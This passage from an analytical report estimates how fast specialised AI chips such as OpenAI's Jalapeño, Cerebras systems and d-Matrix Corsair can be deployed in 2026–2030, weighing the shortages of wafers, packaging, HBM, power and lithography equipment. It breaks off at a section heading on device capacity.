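Requirements often change during design, as when OpenAI's requests helped delay Microsoft's second Maia chip. OpenAI reduced the risk for its own chip by surrounding it with proven parts. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, explains in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that the team wanted to design the system quickly, so it chose AMD's Turin processors for the host computers instead of Nvidia's newer, less mature Vera.

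After tape-out, the factory needs three to four months to process the wafers, and then the processor must be packaged with its HBM. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and engineers began working with actual chips around May 2026, which leaves two to three months for packaging and testing. Etched moved at a similar pace. *Etched Pulls 400+ Engineers From NVIDIA, TSMC & More* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the company taped out its chip earlier in 2026. By 30 June it had built its first racks and received results from early customer tests.

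When the samples arrive, engineers check that they work at the planned speed and power, and get real models running on them. OpenAI had benchmark results after three months of this work. It also had a simulator that matched measured performance to within 5 per cent, so programmers could test code before running it on the hardware.

A serious fault at this point sends the design back to the factory for another round of wafer processing and packaging. By August 2026, OpenAI already had a revised Jalapeño in the factory, intended to improve performance per watt. If the revision moves at the pace of the first version, samples should arrive by about February 2027, so most of the chips OpenAI receives in 2027 will probably be revised ones. The revision need not delay the first deployments, because OpenAI planned to begin those in 2026.

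Qualification means running the chips under real conditions to see how often they fail. OpenAI is collecting reliability data with data-centre partners until January 2027. Because OpenAI is both the designer and the customer, it can decide which faults it will tolerate, whereas a start-up has to satisfy each customer separately.

Jalapeño's stages from design to qualification take 30 months in total, from mid-2024 to about the end of 2026. If the first version had needed a correction before anyone could use it, they would have taken about 36 months.

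Rack assembly depends on many parts besides the AI chip. A Jalapeño system has one rack with 128 of the chips and eight trays of network switches, and a second rack with 16 host computers, each with two AMD processors. The 80,000 Jalapeños that 100 megawatts can power would need 625 pairs of racks and 20,000 host processors. A shortage of switches would stop deployment even if there were enough chips. d-Matrix bought GigaIO's data-centre business in April 2026 to gain engineers with experience of building whole racks.

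Installation can be quick if the site already has a building and a power connection. d-Matrix says customers can put its air-cooled racks into service within days of installing them. If the site still needs either, this stage can take longer than designing the chip.

### Jalapeño's nine months

In the summary of its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI says the chip went "from design to production" in nine months, but in the main text it says the nine months ran from initial design to tape-out. Only the second version can be right, because in June the company had engineering samples in a laboratory and no volume production.

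If the design took nine months, it began in February 2025 for the November 2025 tape-out, but Shan and colleagues say design work began in mid-2024, as OpenAI started hiring the team. Both accounts can be true if the company spent about the first seven months recruiting and deciding what to build, and the nine months cover only the detailed design.

A forecaster needs to know how long it takes to get from the decision to build a chip to having large numbers of them running. For Jalapeño, this takes about 41 months, from mid-2024 to the main output in late 2027. A company starting today at the same pace would reach volume production in the spring of 2030. Using nine months as the full development time would give a date of September 2027, more than two and a half years too early.

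The first deployments will be small. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that Broadcom expected commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by the end of 2026, while OpenAI said large volumes would come in 2027. In late October 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* still said that OpenAI planned to use Jalapeño later that year. OpenAI also intended to buy Google's TPUs, which suggests that it does not expect its own chip to meet its needs soon.

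Shan and colleagues expect a gradual rise during 2027, which greatly reduces the capacity the chips can add that year. Suppose output doubles every quarter and each quarter's chips start work three months after the quarter ends. The final quarter then produces 53 per cent of the year's chips, so only 47 per cent are running on 31 December. Average capacity in use during 2027 is 7 per cent of what the year's chips will eventually provide. Even if OpenAI met its schedule, Jalapeño would add much more capacity in 2028 than in 2027.

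### From 100 megawatts to 10 gigawatts

OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeños. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relays a report of 1 December 2026 that OpenAI was also in talks to install about 300 megawatts in a data centre leased from SoftBank-backed SB Energy. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for 240,000 Jalapeños.

SB Energy still has to borrow billions of dollars to build out the site, and lenders were discussing interest rates in the high teens. At 18 per cent, a year's delay would cost $180 million in interest for every billion borrowed. Reuters could not verify the report, which suggests the size of project OpenAI has in mind but is weak evidence of when these chips will run.

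OpenAI and Broadcom plan to have 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators installed by the end of 2029. That would be about 8 million chips with Jalapeño's power draw, or fewer if the 10 gigawatts includes cooling or if later generations draw more power. If 400 megawatts were running at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have to install the remaining 9.6 gigawatts in two years, or 3.8 million chips a year.

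Broadcom has already supplied chips at nearly that rate. Its TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents. If they were all TPU v7s, that would be about 870,000 chips, or 3.5 million a year. But Google began working on TPUs more than a decade ago, whereas OpenAI's plan allows three years from the first deployment.

Money may be a more immediate limit than Broadcom's experience. Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was nearly 20 per cent below its fourth-quarter revenue target. Its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion since September. Ten gigawatts by the end of 2029 is therefore better treated as an upper limit than a central forecast.

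### Other specialised chips

The table compares Jalapeño with five other products. For the start-ups, the starting date is when the company was founded, which may be years before work on the current chip began. A dash means there is no reliable public date or quantity.

| Chip | Start | Tape-out | First customer | Volume production | Latest known quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Jalapeño | mid-2024 | November 2025 | planned for end of 2026 | planned for 2027 | samples; talks on 300 MW |
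| d-Matrix Corsair | 2019 | – | – | "full production" in June 2026 | – |
| Etched's chip | 2022 | early 2026 | promised for summer 2026 | – | first racks; over $1 billion in contracts |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 2017 | before August 2024 | – | planned for 2026 | – |
| Cerebras CS-3 and CS-4 | 2015 | – | 2019, with an earlier system | CS-4 close to full production in November 2026 | about 700 MW of sites contracted for end of 2027 |
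| Groq's LPU | 2016 | – | – | – | – |

SambaNova's SN50 and Taalas's HC1 are missing because they lack reliable production dates and quantities. Taalas's two-month turnaround covers only adapting an existing design to a new model, and excludes the time to develop the first chip or increase production.

FuriosaAI, a South Korean start-up, is an example of how long a small company can take to reach volume production. Jacobs, in *Startup FuriosaAI moves toward mass production with an AI chip*, describes how it used up its first funding of under $1 million, took out loans and delayed executives' salaries in 2019. Engineers from Google, Meta and Amazon saw its RNGD chip working at a conference in August 2024, but mass production was not due until 2026, at least 16 months later. The company aimed to match Nvidia's A100 and H100 while using less power. By 2026 Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell and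 was preparing Rubin, so the chip had to compete with GPUs one or two generations newer than its original targets.

These cases do not support a meaningful estimate of the median delay. Only Cerebras has missed a dated commitment where both the promise and the outcome are public, and that delay is ongoing. d-Matrix promised volume shipments from the summer of 2026, and Etched promised its first racks that same summer. Neither specified a quantity, so a few racks could have fulfilled either promise. Jalapeño's deadline for first use is the end of December.

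The delay of about six months to Microsoft's second Maia chip is one more example from outside this group. Together with the open-ended delay at Cerebras, it suggests adding six to twelve months to a start-up's date for volume deployment. This is a judgement based on very few cases, and a forecaster should widen the allowance for a company that has not yet tested its first samples.

### Cerebras and its contract with OpenAI

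Cerebras provides the best evidence on actual deployment because it went public in May 2026 and has to file accounts. In January 2026 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) valued the deal at more than $10 billion, and later reports put it above $20 billion.

Claw Times, a small news site, gives the schedule as 250 megawatts a year from 2026, with options for another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, and reports a $1 billion loan to pay for data centres. The accounts Cerebras (2026) published in August show a loan of that size but do not confirm the yearly schedule.

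By the end of September, Cerebras had provided less capacity than its contract with OpenAI required. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report on the company's results, says delays could continue into parts of 2027. OpenAI has been earning credits since 1 October, and each day of delay shortens the term of the affected part of the contract. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, attributed the delays to land, power connections and data-centre construction rather than a lack of chips.

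A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI was paying for 30 to 60 megawatts of capacity in the third quarter. The contract is worth $20 billion for 750 megawatts, or about $27 million per megawatt over its life. OpenAI supplied 34 per cent of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue, according to Prior, or between $72 million and $79 million depending on the accounting method. The estimate assumes that payments for each megawatt are spread evenly over three to five years, but any plausible period leaves Cerebras far short of 250 megawatts.

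Cerebras planned to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, but it forecast much slower growth in revenue. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) gives the company's revenue forecast for the year as $940 million to $960 million, about 86 per cent more than the $510 million that the research firm Sacra reports for 2025. Some lag is normal, since capacity added late in the year produces few sales before January and cloud customers pay over time. Even so, a forecaster who multiplied 2025 deployments by ten would have greatly overestimated those in 2026.

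The shortage of sites is also limiting Cerebras's cloud revenue, which should stay roughly flat in the fourth quarter because new data-centre capacity is not ready. The company expects total revenue, on its own adjusted measure, to rise from $231 million in the third quarter to between $310 million and $330 million in the fourth, so most of the increase has to come from selling hardware. More capacity was due to start arriving in December, with larger additions during 2027, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026).

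Cerebras had about 700 gross megawatts under contract in November for delivery by the end of 2027, up from just over 600 in August. A gross figure normally includes cooling and other site equipment, so less than 700 megawatts would reach the computers. If the schedule in Claw Times is correct, OpenAI alone is due 500 megawatts by then. Selling to companies with their own data centres could reduce the power Cerebras needs to contract for itself. Its systems for Microsoft and Oracle will run in those companies' data centres, with revenue from Microsoft expected in early 2027 and the Oracle service due that summer.

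Cerebras expects its revenue to triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion, and it will have to change products during that expansion. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports that the company's next processor was already in system testing in November and that the CS-5 system built around it should appear in summer 2027. The CS-4 was still approaching full production at that point, so it may have less than a year before its successor arrives.

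### Does an established supplier shorten the ramp?

Nvidia's Rubin taped out in October 2025 and OpenAI's Jalapeño in November, which makes their schedules useful to compare. Shan and colleagues report that Rubin systems were beginning to ship to customers in late August 2026, ten months after tape-out. If OpenAI meets its deadline, Jalapeño will reach its first commercial use about 13 months after tape-out, and most of its volume will come a year after that.

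Nvidia's advantage lies mainly in manufacturing and delivery. Shan and colleagues judge that OpenAI got its software working well on Jalapeño faster than Nvidia did on Rubin, even though OpenAI started from nothing. But Nvidia already had suppliers, rack designs and customers familiar with its systems. OpenAI relied on partners for some of this experience, working with Broadcom on the chip and Celestica on the boards and racks.

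In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's specialised inference technology for $20 billion, giving the design access to Nvidia's sales and manufacturing organisation. The Groq 3 LPU joined Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in 2026. That is much quicker than designing a comparable chip from scratch, but Groq had been developing the technology since 2016.

There is no reliable count of the LPUs Nvidia has shipped since the deal. The start of Rubin shipments does not show how many LPUs have shipped, because customers can run decode on Rubin GPUs without LPUs. The deal's price does not indicate volume either, because Nvidia may have paid partly for the engineers or to keep the technology from a competitor.

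On 1 December 2026 Nvidia also announced a partnership with Cerebras, a direct rival in fast decode. Nvidia's GB300 racks will process the prompts, Cerebras's CS-3 systems will generate the answers, and Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate them. Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather keep half of a customer's inference work than lose all of it. Another reason may be that Nvidia cannot yet supply enough LPUs, but the announcement alone is poor evidence for that.

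Such partnerships can shorten qualification, because customers can add the new chip to a system they already use. Cerebras announced a similar arrangement with AMD in July 2026 and planned to have it in production in the fourth quarter. Both partners already had working products, so this interval of three to five months covers only integration and can't be used to estimate how long a new chip takes to develop.

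An established supplier probably saves several months between tape-out and first delivery, and more during the rise to full volume. Its experience helps much less with buildings and electricity. Cerebras had been selling systems since 2019 by the time it signed with OpenAI, but it still fell behind because the sites were not ready.

### How much company announcements are worth

In June 2026 d-Matrix announced that Corsair was in "full production", though volume shipments had yet to begin. "Full production" usually means that a factory is making the final design in regular runs. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the company has got past the main design risks, and it narrows the range of likely dates for first delivery. It does not show how many chips will be made, since a chip can be in full production at a few thousand units a year or at a million.

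Reports of strong demand deserve the least weight because they involve no commitment. d-Matrix said demand had surged, and Cerebras said its pipeline of potential business had grown more than tenfold in a few months. But a supplier may be talking to several buyers, each of whom may be negotiating with other suppliers for the same project. Demonstrations deserve only slightly more weight. OpenAI used FuriosaAI's chip at an event in Seoul while already developing its own chip with Broadcom.

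Signed contracts are more informative, but their value has to be converted into computing capacity. In June 2026, Etched reported more than $1 billion in contracts. At the earlier illustrative price of $30,000 per GPU replacement, $1 billion buys the equivalent of about 33,000 GPUs. If each has the capacity of 2.5 H100s, the total is around 83,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of one per cent of the estimated worldwide additions in 2026.

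The best public measure of a listed company's signed orders is its remaining performance obligations, the contracted sales it has not yet recorded as revenue. Cerebras had $26.1 billion of these at the end of September, about 27 times its expected revenue for 2026. Even at its planned 2027 revenue, Cerebras would need nine years to fulfil them. Customers have made serious commitments, but the total is a poor guide to how much Cerebras can install next year.

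Orders also depend on the customer's finances. Cerebras's shares fell almost 18 per cent in a day after the report on OpenAI's revenue, because so much of Cerebras's order book comes from OpenAI. Signed capacity is a reasonable upper limit on what the customer will install by the contract date. The central forecast should be for less capacity or a later date, especially if the sites do not yet have power.

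Recorded revenue is harder to inflate than an order book, since it follows delivery or use. Cerebras's expected revenue for all of 2026 is about 1.6 per cent of what buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. The comparison is rough because much of Cerebras's income comes from renting out computers, which spreads the payments over several years. Revenue is still a better guide to the company's present size than its order book.

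A capacity forecast needs the number of installed chips, but companies seldom publish it. The limits of a service can provide a clue. Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second, and OpenAI previewed a faster service tier for that model, called Ultrafast, in August 2026. In November, Feldman said that Cerebras did not have enough capacity to roll out Ultrafast broadly.

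## Factory inputs and electricity

Cerebras fell behind in 2026 because it lacked sites with power, while the largest cloud companies mainly lacked chips. A low-power chip helps with a power shortage, but it helps with a chip shortage only if it needs less silicon or memory than a GPU, or is made on a production line that GPU makers do not use.

### What a chip is made from

A chip factory prints processors on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across, and then cuts the processors apart. Each generation of the process is named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. One 3-nanometre wafer yields about six Rubin GPUs or 14 of Google's TPU v7s. These yields follow from estimates in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) of how many AI chips TSMC could make from wafers now used for phones.

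A processor with HBM also needs advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

| Chip | Process | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 4 nm, a version of the 5 nm process | CoWoS | 288 GB of HBM3E |
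| Nvidia Rubin | 3 nm | CoWoS | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 3 nm | advanced packaging | HBM4 |
| d-Matrix Corsair | 6 nm, a version of the 7 nm process | ordinary organic substrate | SRAM and LPDDR5 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, of which 60 per cent went on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 16 per cent on packaging and 13 per cent on processor wafers. A component that accounts for a small share of the cost can still limit production, since extra HBM can't replace a missing processor.

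### How the shortage moved

The next table gives world supply in 2025 and the share that the same four companies used, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates. Growth in HBM includes price changes because Epoch AI measures it in dollars.

| Input | Supply in 2025 | Growth from 2024 | Share used by the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, 3 and 5 nm | 3.8 million | 53% | 10% |
| CoWoS wafers | 640,000 | 83% | 87% |
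| HBM | $35 billion | 94% | 90% |

Packaging ran short first. The four companies took 98 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled this capacity, and the four companies' share fell to about 84 per cent by the end of 2025. Over the same period, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tighter limit. Blackwell GPUs carry far more HBM than their predecessors, and the four companies' share of HBM supply rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

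Processor wafers were a less strict limit in those years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that phone and PC makers used most of them, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new factory.

In 2026 that source began to run out. Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's new TPUs all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as do Nvidia's Vera host processor and the switches that connect its racks. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. TSMC could still make about 700,000 more Rubins if it moved a quarter of the phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to AI in 2026 and there was enough HBM and packaging for the extra chips.

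TSMC has raised output quickly. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts its 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, still too little to meet demand. TSMC's accounts support that figure. If each wafer sells for $20,000 and wafers make up about 85 per cent of revenue, as they did in late 2025, TSMC sold about 170,000 a month.

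The same method gives 190,000 to 220,000 wafers a month for the third quarter, depending on how much of the expected price rise had taken effect, compared with about 110,000 a year earlier. Wafer output therefore grew 1.7- to 2-fold, while AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The rest of the growth has to come from better chips and from wafers that would otherwise have gone to phone makers.

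The evidence on packaging is mixed. Chiam and colleagues found in March that the shortage was easing. But in July C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both chip processes and of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging.

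The capacity figures Epoch AI uses help explain the disagreement. CoWoS packaging capacity was on course to grow by about 43 per cent during 2026, half the previous year's rate, to between 90,000 and 110,000 wafers a month. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for processors it cannot make.

Packaging is also the easiest of these inputs to buy elsewhere. TSMC has outsourced some of it to specialists such as Amkor, and Google and Amazon are starting to use Intel's competing method, EMIB. Wei welcomed the competition because it lets TSMC sell more wafers. In October, TSMC's finance chief promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

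HBM has no such alternative. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out, and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Profit margins also suggest that memory is scarce. On the July call Wei said he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent, while TSMC's was 67.7 per cent. But TSMC's lower margin is weak evidence that wafers are easier to get, because the company avoids sudden price rises so as not to drive customers out of business.

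3-nanometre wafers are probably the scarcest factory input at the end of 2026, with HBM close behind. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM if customers pay enough, but TSMC has to finish new buildings before it can install more equipment, although it is also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production.

### Displacement

Displacement is the GPU capacity that nobody builds because a specialised chip has used a scarce input. Let *q* be the specialised chip's output and *a* the amount of the scarce input it uses, both as fractions of a GPU's. Moving that input from GPUs to specialised chips changes total output by

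*q* / *a* − 1

Suppose an inference chip has 0.8 of a GPU's output, half its power draw and the same wafer area. If wafers are the limit, *a* is 1 and switching from GPUs to this chip cuts capacity by 20 per cent. If power is the limit, *a* is 0.5 and switching to the same chip, with the same benchmark results, raises capacity by 60 per cent.

Wafers and power are often scarce at the same time. Suppose there are enough wafers for a million chips of either type. The table shows total output, measured in GPUs, for different amounts of power.

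| Power available | Only GPUs | Only inference chips | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 1,000,000 GPUs | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 (all GPUs) |
| Enough for 800,000 GPUs | 800,000 | 800,000 | 920,000 |
| Enough for 500,000 GPUs | 500,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 (all inference chips) |

In the middle row, 600,000 GPUs and 400,000 inference chips use up all the wafers and all the power, and produce 15 per cent more than either chip could alone. From that point, wafers for one more chip would add 0.6 of a GPU's output, and power for one more GPU would add 0.4. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) similarly gives chips and power separate scarcity prices in a model of a company that serves several AI models under a power cap. The low-power chip is worth most to the companies with the least power for each wafer they can buy.

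A buyer may also gain from inference chips even when they reduce the world's total computing output. Suppose two companies each have power for 500,000 GPUs, and there are wafers for a million chips. If both companies use only GPUs, their combined output is that of a million GPUs. If the first company outbids the second for all the wafers and makes inference chips, its output rises from the equivalent of 500,000 GPUs to 800,000, but the second company gets no chips and total output falls by 20 per cent. OpenAI is short of data-centre power, so it has a good reason to want Jalapeño even if wafers limit the world's supply.

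If a forecaster has to choose between the two simple cases, switching to this chip raises expected capacity as long as the probability that wafers are the limit is below 75 per cent.

### Jalapeño uses the same inputs as GPUs

Jalapeño resembles the chip in the example. In OpenAI's tests on larger models, it did about 0.8 times as much work as a GB300 at half the rated power. If wafer supply is the limit, it adds capacity for those models only if it uses less than about 0.8 times the GB300's wafer area.

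Jalapeño has about 70 per cent of the memory bandwidth of Rubin, its main competitor in 2027. If their memory stacks run at similar speeds, it also uses about 70 per cent as much HBM. It draws 30 to 39 per cent as much power, so at equal performance per watt it would do the same share of the work. Moving HBM from Rubin to Jalapeño would then cut the computing output from that HBM by 44 to 57 per cent. Even if Jalapeño did 1.5 times as much work per watt as Rubin, the loss would be 17 to 35 per cent.

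The estimate is rough because operators would choose Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip, partly for speeds at which GPUs are inefficient. For ordinary traffic, though, the high memory bandwidth that helps Jalapeño save power is a disadvantage when the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the limit. Jalapeño is likely to add to world capacity mainly at sites that are short of power.

### Corsair avoids them, up to a point

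Corsair uses an older process, an organic substrate and LPDDR5 memory, so it does not compete for 3-nanometre wafers, CoWoS or HBM. d-Matrix says it has also secured several years of components and manufacturing. If none of these inputs would otherwise have gone into GPUs, making the chips displaces no GPU production, and all of their computing capacity is additional.

A 6-nanometre order may take up equipment that could have helped to make GPUs. TSMC now shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and Chiam and colleagues report that it moves some steps of 3-nanometre production to other factories. TSMC has not published how much capacity it can shift this way, but each 6-nanometre wafer probably has only a small effect on GPU production, since older equipment can do only some of the steps.

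LPDDR5 and other ordinary DRAM, which are cheaper than HBM, are also in short supply. HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4. As memory makers devote more wafers to HBM, they have fewer left for other memory. Demand for ordinary DRAM is rising too, partly because each Vera host processor comes with 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

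Weak sales of phones and PCs free up little DRAM. By the same estimates, a 10 per cent fall in consumer device shipments would free only about 3 per cent of supply. By March 2026 ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so manufacturers no longer had their earlier reason to favour HBM.

A chip with LPDDR5 still displaces less than one with HBM. By the ratios above, 288 GB of LPDDR5, as much memory as a Rubin has, takes as much wafer capacity as about 72 to 96 GB of HBM. d-Matrix's supply contracts protect its schedule but don't change the worldwide calculation, because other companies can't buy the memory it has reserved.

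Corsair also needs electricity, so in a data centre at its power limit it displaces GPUs like any other chip, no matter how easily d-Matrix can make it. The exception is a building that cannot house the newest GPU racks, as with Axelera's air-cooled servers.

### Contracts made years ahead

Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a new process and its products, prepare the factories and reach high volume. TSMC therefore plans capacity with its customers long before they need it, and companies that can commit early get the largest shares. Nvidia and Apple dominate its most advanced capacity, according to Chen's sources. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argues that Nvidia secured its allocation early and left Google short of capacity.

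Unsigned notes on the interview, *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, put Nvidia's share of 3-nanometre capacity at more than 70 per cent by 2027. If that is right, and AI takes 86 per cent overall, all other AI chips made on the process, from Google's TPUs to Jalapeño, must share about 16 per cent of output. The notes are second-hand, so the exact share is uncertain.

For a start-up, getting priority at the factory and paying for wafers are bigger difficulties than the number of wafers it needs. The 42,000 GPU replacements in the earlier break-even example would need about 6,600 wafers if they used as much silicon as Rubin GPUs. TSMC makes roughly that many 3-nanometre wafers in a day. But at $20,000 each, the wafers would cost more than $130 million, which the start-up would need before it could sell a chip. Memory usually costs more than the wafers.

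TSMC also has to decide which customers' forecasts to believe. Wei told analysts that each customer gives him its true demand, but that the sum of these figures is not the true total. The company checks the progress of data centre buildings and racks to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. These checks probably favour cloud companies with large sites under construction over a start-up whose customers have not yet found a site.

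Large buyers can also pay for new supply. Epoch AI reports that some have offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Companies that want more HBM than their contracts provide will probably have to pay above the contracted price. Large buyers also pay in advance for electricity. Patel says that much of Google's $180 billion of capital spending in 2026 goes on deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029, construction for 2027 and advance payments for power.

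Committing early is risky because a company that overestimates demand pays for capacity it can't use. Patel describes how Anthropic signed fewer computing contracts than OpenAI because it feared bankruptcy if revenue fell short. Its revenue then grew faster than expected, and it had to turn to suppliers it would earlier have avoided.

Allocations do change. Chen reports that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, has recently received more 3-nanometre capacity after taping out more AI chips. But Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of computing, so its experience is weak evidence of how a start-up would fare. d-Matrix is the more relevant case, and it obtained its supply by avoiding the 3-nanometre process. Any small company that needs 3-nanometre wafers and HBM but has announced no contracts for them will probably grow slowly in 2027.

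### What will limit supply through 2030

Analysts disagree about whether electricity is the bottleneck. In a model on a Stanford course website, energy is the current bottleneck because energy capacity grows by 15 per cent a year and chip production by 45 per cent. Growth rates alone cannot establish this, since a slow-growing input is not a constraint while there is spare supply. The model's rate for chips is also far below the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in the computing power of chips sold.

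TSMC takes the opposite view. In January 2026 its management said that the big cloud companies had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In October the company said it had sent teams to inspect construction and power at American data centres and found the cloud companies well prepared, according to 张's *台积電法説会*, a Chinese transcript of the call. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors that customers can use its chips, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026 and would lose heavily if those chips sat in storage.

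Both views can be right for different companies. The largest buyers reserved power years ago, while Cerebras and OpenAI have struggled to get enough. Zhu notes that the available power also varies over time, because grid operators increasingly ask large users to cut consumption at short notice.

New factories should relieve the wafer shortage gradually. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nanometres. One new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan by the end of that year. Finished chips go on sale about ten weeks after their wafers leave the factory, so most of the relief will come in 2028.

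Patel expects chip-making equipment, specifically extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, to become the main limit by 2030, and thinks the United States will manage to supply enough power. These machines print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to the notes on his interview, ASML makes about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, and 3.5 machines support one gigawatt of AI chips, so a total of about 700 machines by 2030 would support 200 gigawatts. This figure makes most sense as a limit on yearly production, since each machine works for many years.

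Current trends would reach that limit at about the time Patel predicts. Epoch AI finds that leading chips do about 40 per cent more work per watt each year. If the computing capacity added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, the power it needs grows about 1.8-fold (2.5 / 1.4). Patel estimates that America is adding roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. At that growth rate, America alone would add 64 gigawatts in 2028 and about 200 in 2030. The limit assumes that AI uses every EUV machine, but phones and PCs need some of them, so the equipment limit would arrive somewhat earlier.

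The same arithmetic weakens the case for Patel's confidence about power. Finding sites for 200 gigawatts a year is much harder than finding them for 20, and AI data centres worldwide had only tens of gigawatts at the end of 2025. If growth continues at its present rate, equipment and power could both become limits before 2030, though neither may become one if growth slows because buyers run short of money.

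In July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described the supply of equipment as tight. An analyst on the July call said that ASML had just announced an increase in EUV capacity for 2028, which would raise the limit on chip production if ASML delivers it.

Wafers and HBM are therefore the most likely worldwide limits in 2027 and much of 2028, while power limits particular companies. After that, the evidence is too weak to say whether equipment or power will be the main limit. An equipment shortage would affect low-power chips in the same way as a wafer shortage, because a chip that saves electricity but uses as much 3-nanometre silicon as a GPU needs just as much time on EUV machines. Chips made on an older process need fewer passes through those machines and could keep adding capacity after 3-nanometre production reaches its limit.

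## Low-power chips in phones, PCs and other devices

Running AI models on phones and laptops could avoid some of the shortages that hold back data-centre chips, because these devices need no data-centre site or new grid connection. People also buy more than a billion of them a year. But little of their potential AI capacity becomes usable, mainly because each device serves one person and sits idle for most of the day.

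### What the devices contain

A phone's NPU shares its memory with every app. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives specifications for the iPhone 16 Pro and the Mac Studio, a high-end desktop computer. The table compares them with the H100.

| | iPhone 16 Pro | Mac Studio (M4 Max chip) | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 35 trillion | – | nearly 2,000 trillion |
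| Memory | 8 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 60 GB/s | 546 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Power | about 12 W | estimates from 40 to 240 W | 700 W |

The phone has about 1/57 of the H100's arithmetic rate, 1/56 of its bandwidth and 1/58 of its power draw, so it has almost no advantage per watt over a GPU from 2022. This comparison slightly understates the phone's efficiency, because the 12 watts cover the whole processor while the arithmetic rate covers only the NPU.

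Devices other than phones and PCs use separate chips, which Reuther and colleagues group by use. The smallest detect wake words or read sensors, larger ones go into cameras, small drones and robots, and the largest help to drive cars. The consultancy Deloitte puts the market for AI chips in robots, drones and vehicles at under $5 billion in 2026, compared with $250 billion to $300 billion for chips in AI data centres.

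Phones and PCs are far more numerous, but their sales are falling. The market research firm IDC expects makers to ship 1.09 billion phones and 255 million PCs in 2026, about 14 per cent fewer of each than in 2025, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone shipments in the third quarter fell 22 per cent from a year earlier. The main cause is the memory shortage. Contracts and AI orders now take up about half of memory makers' capacity.

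### From a billion devices to usable capacity

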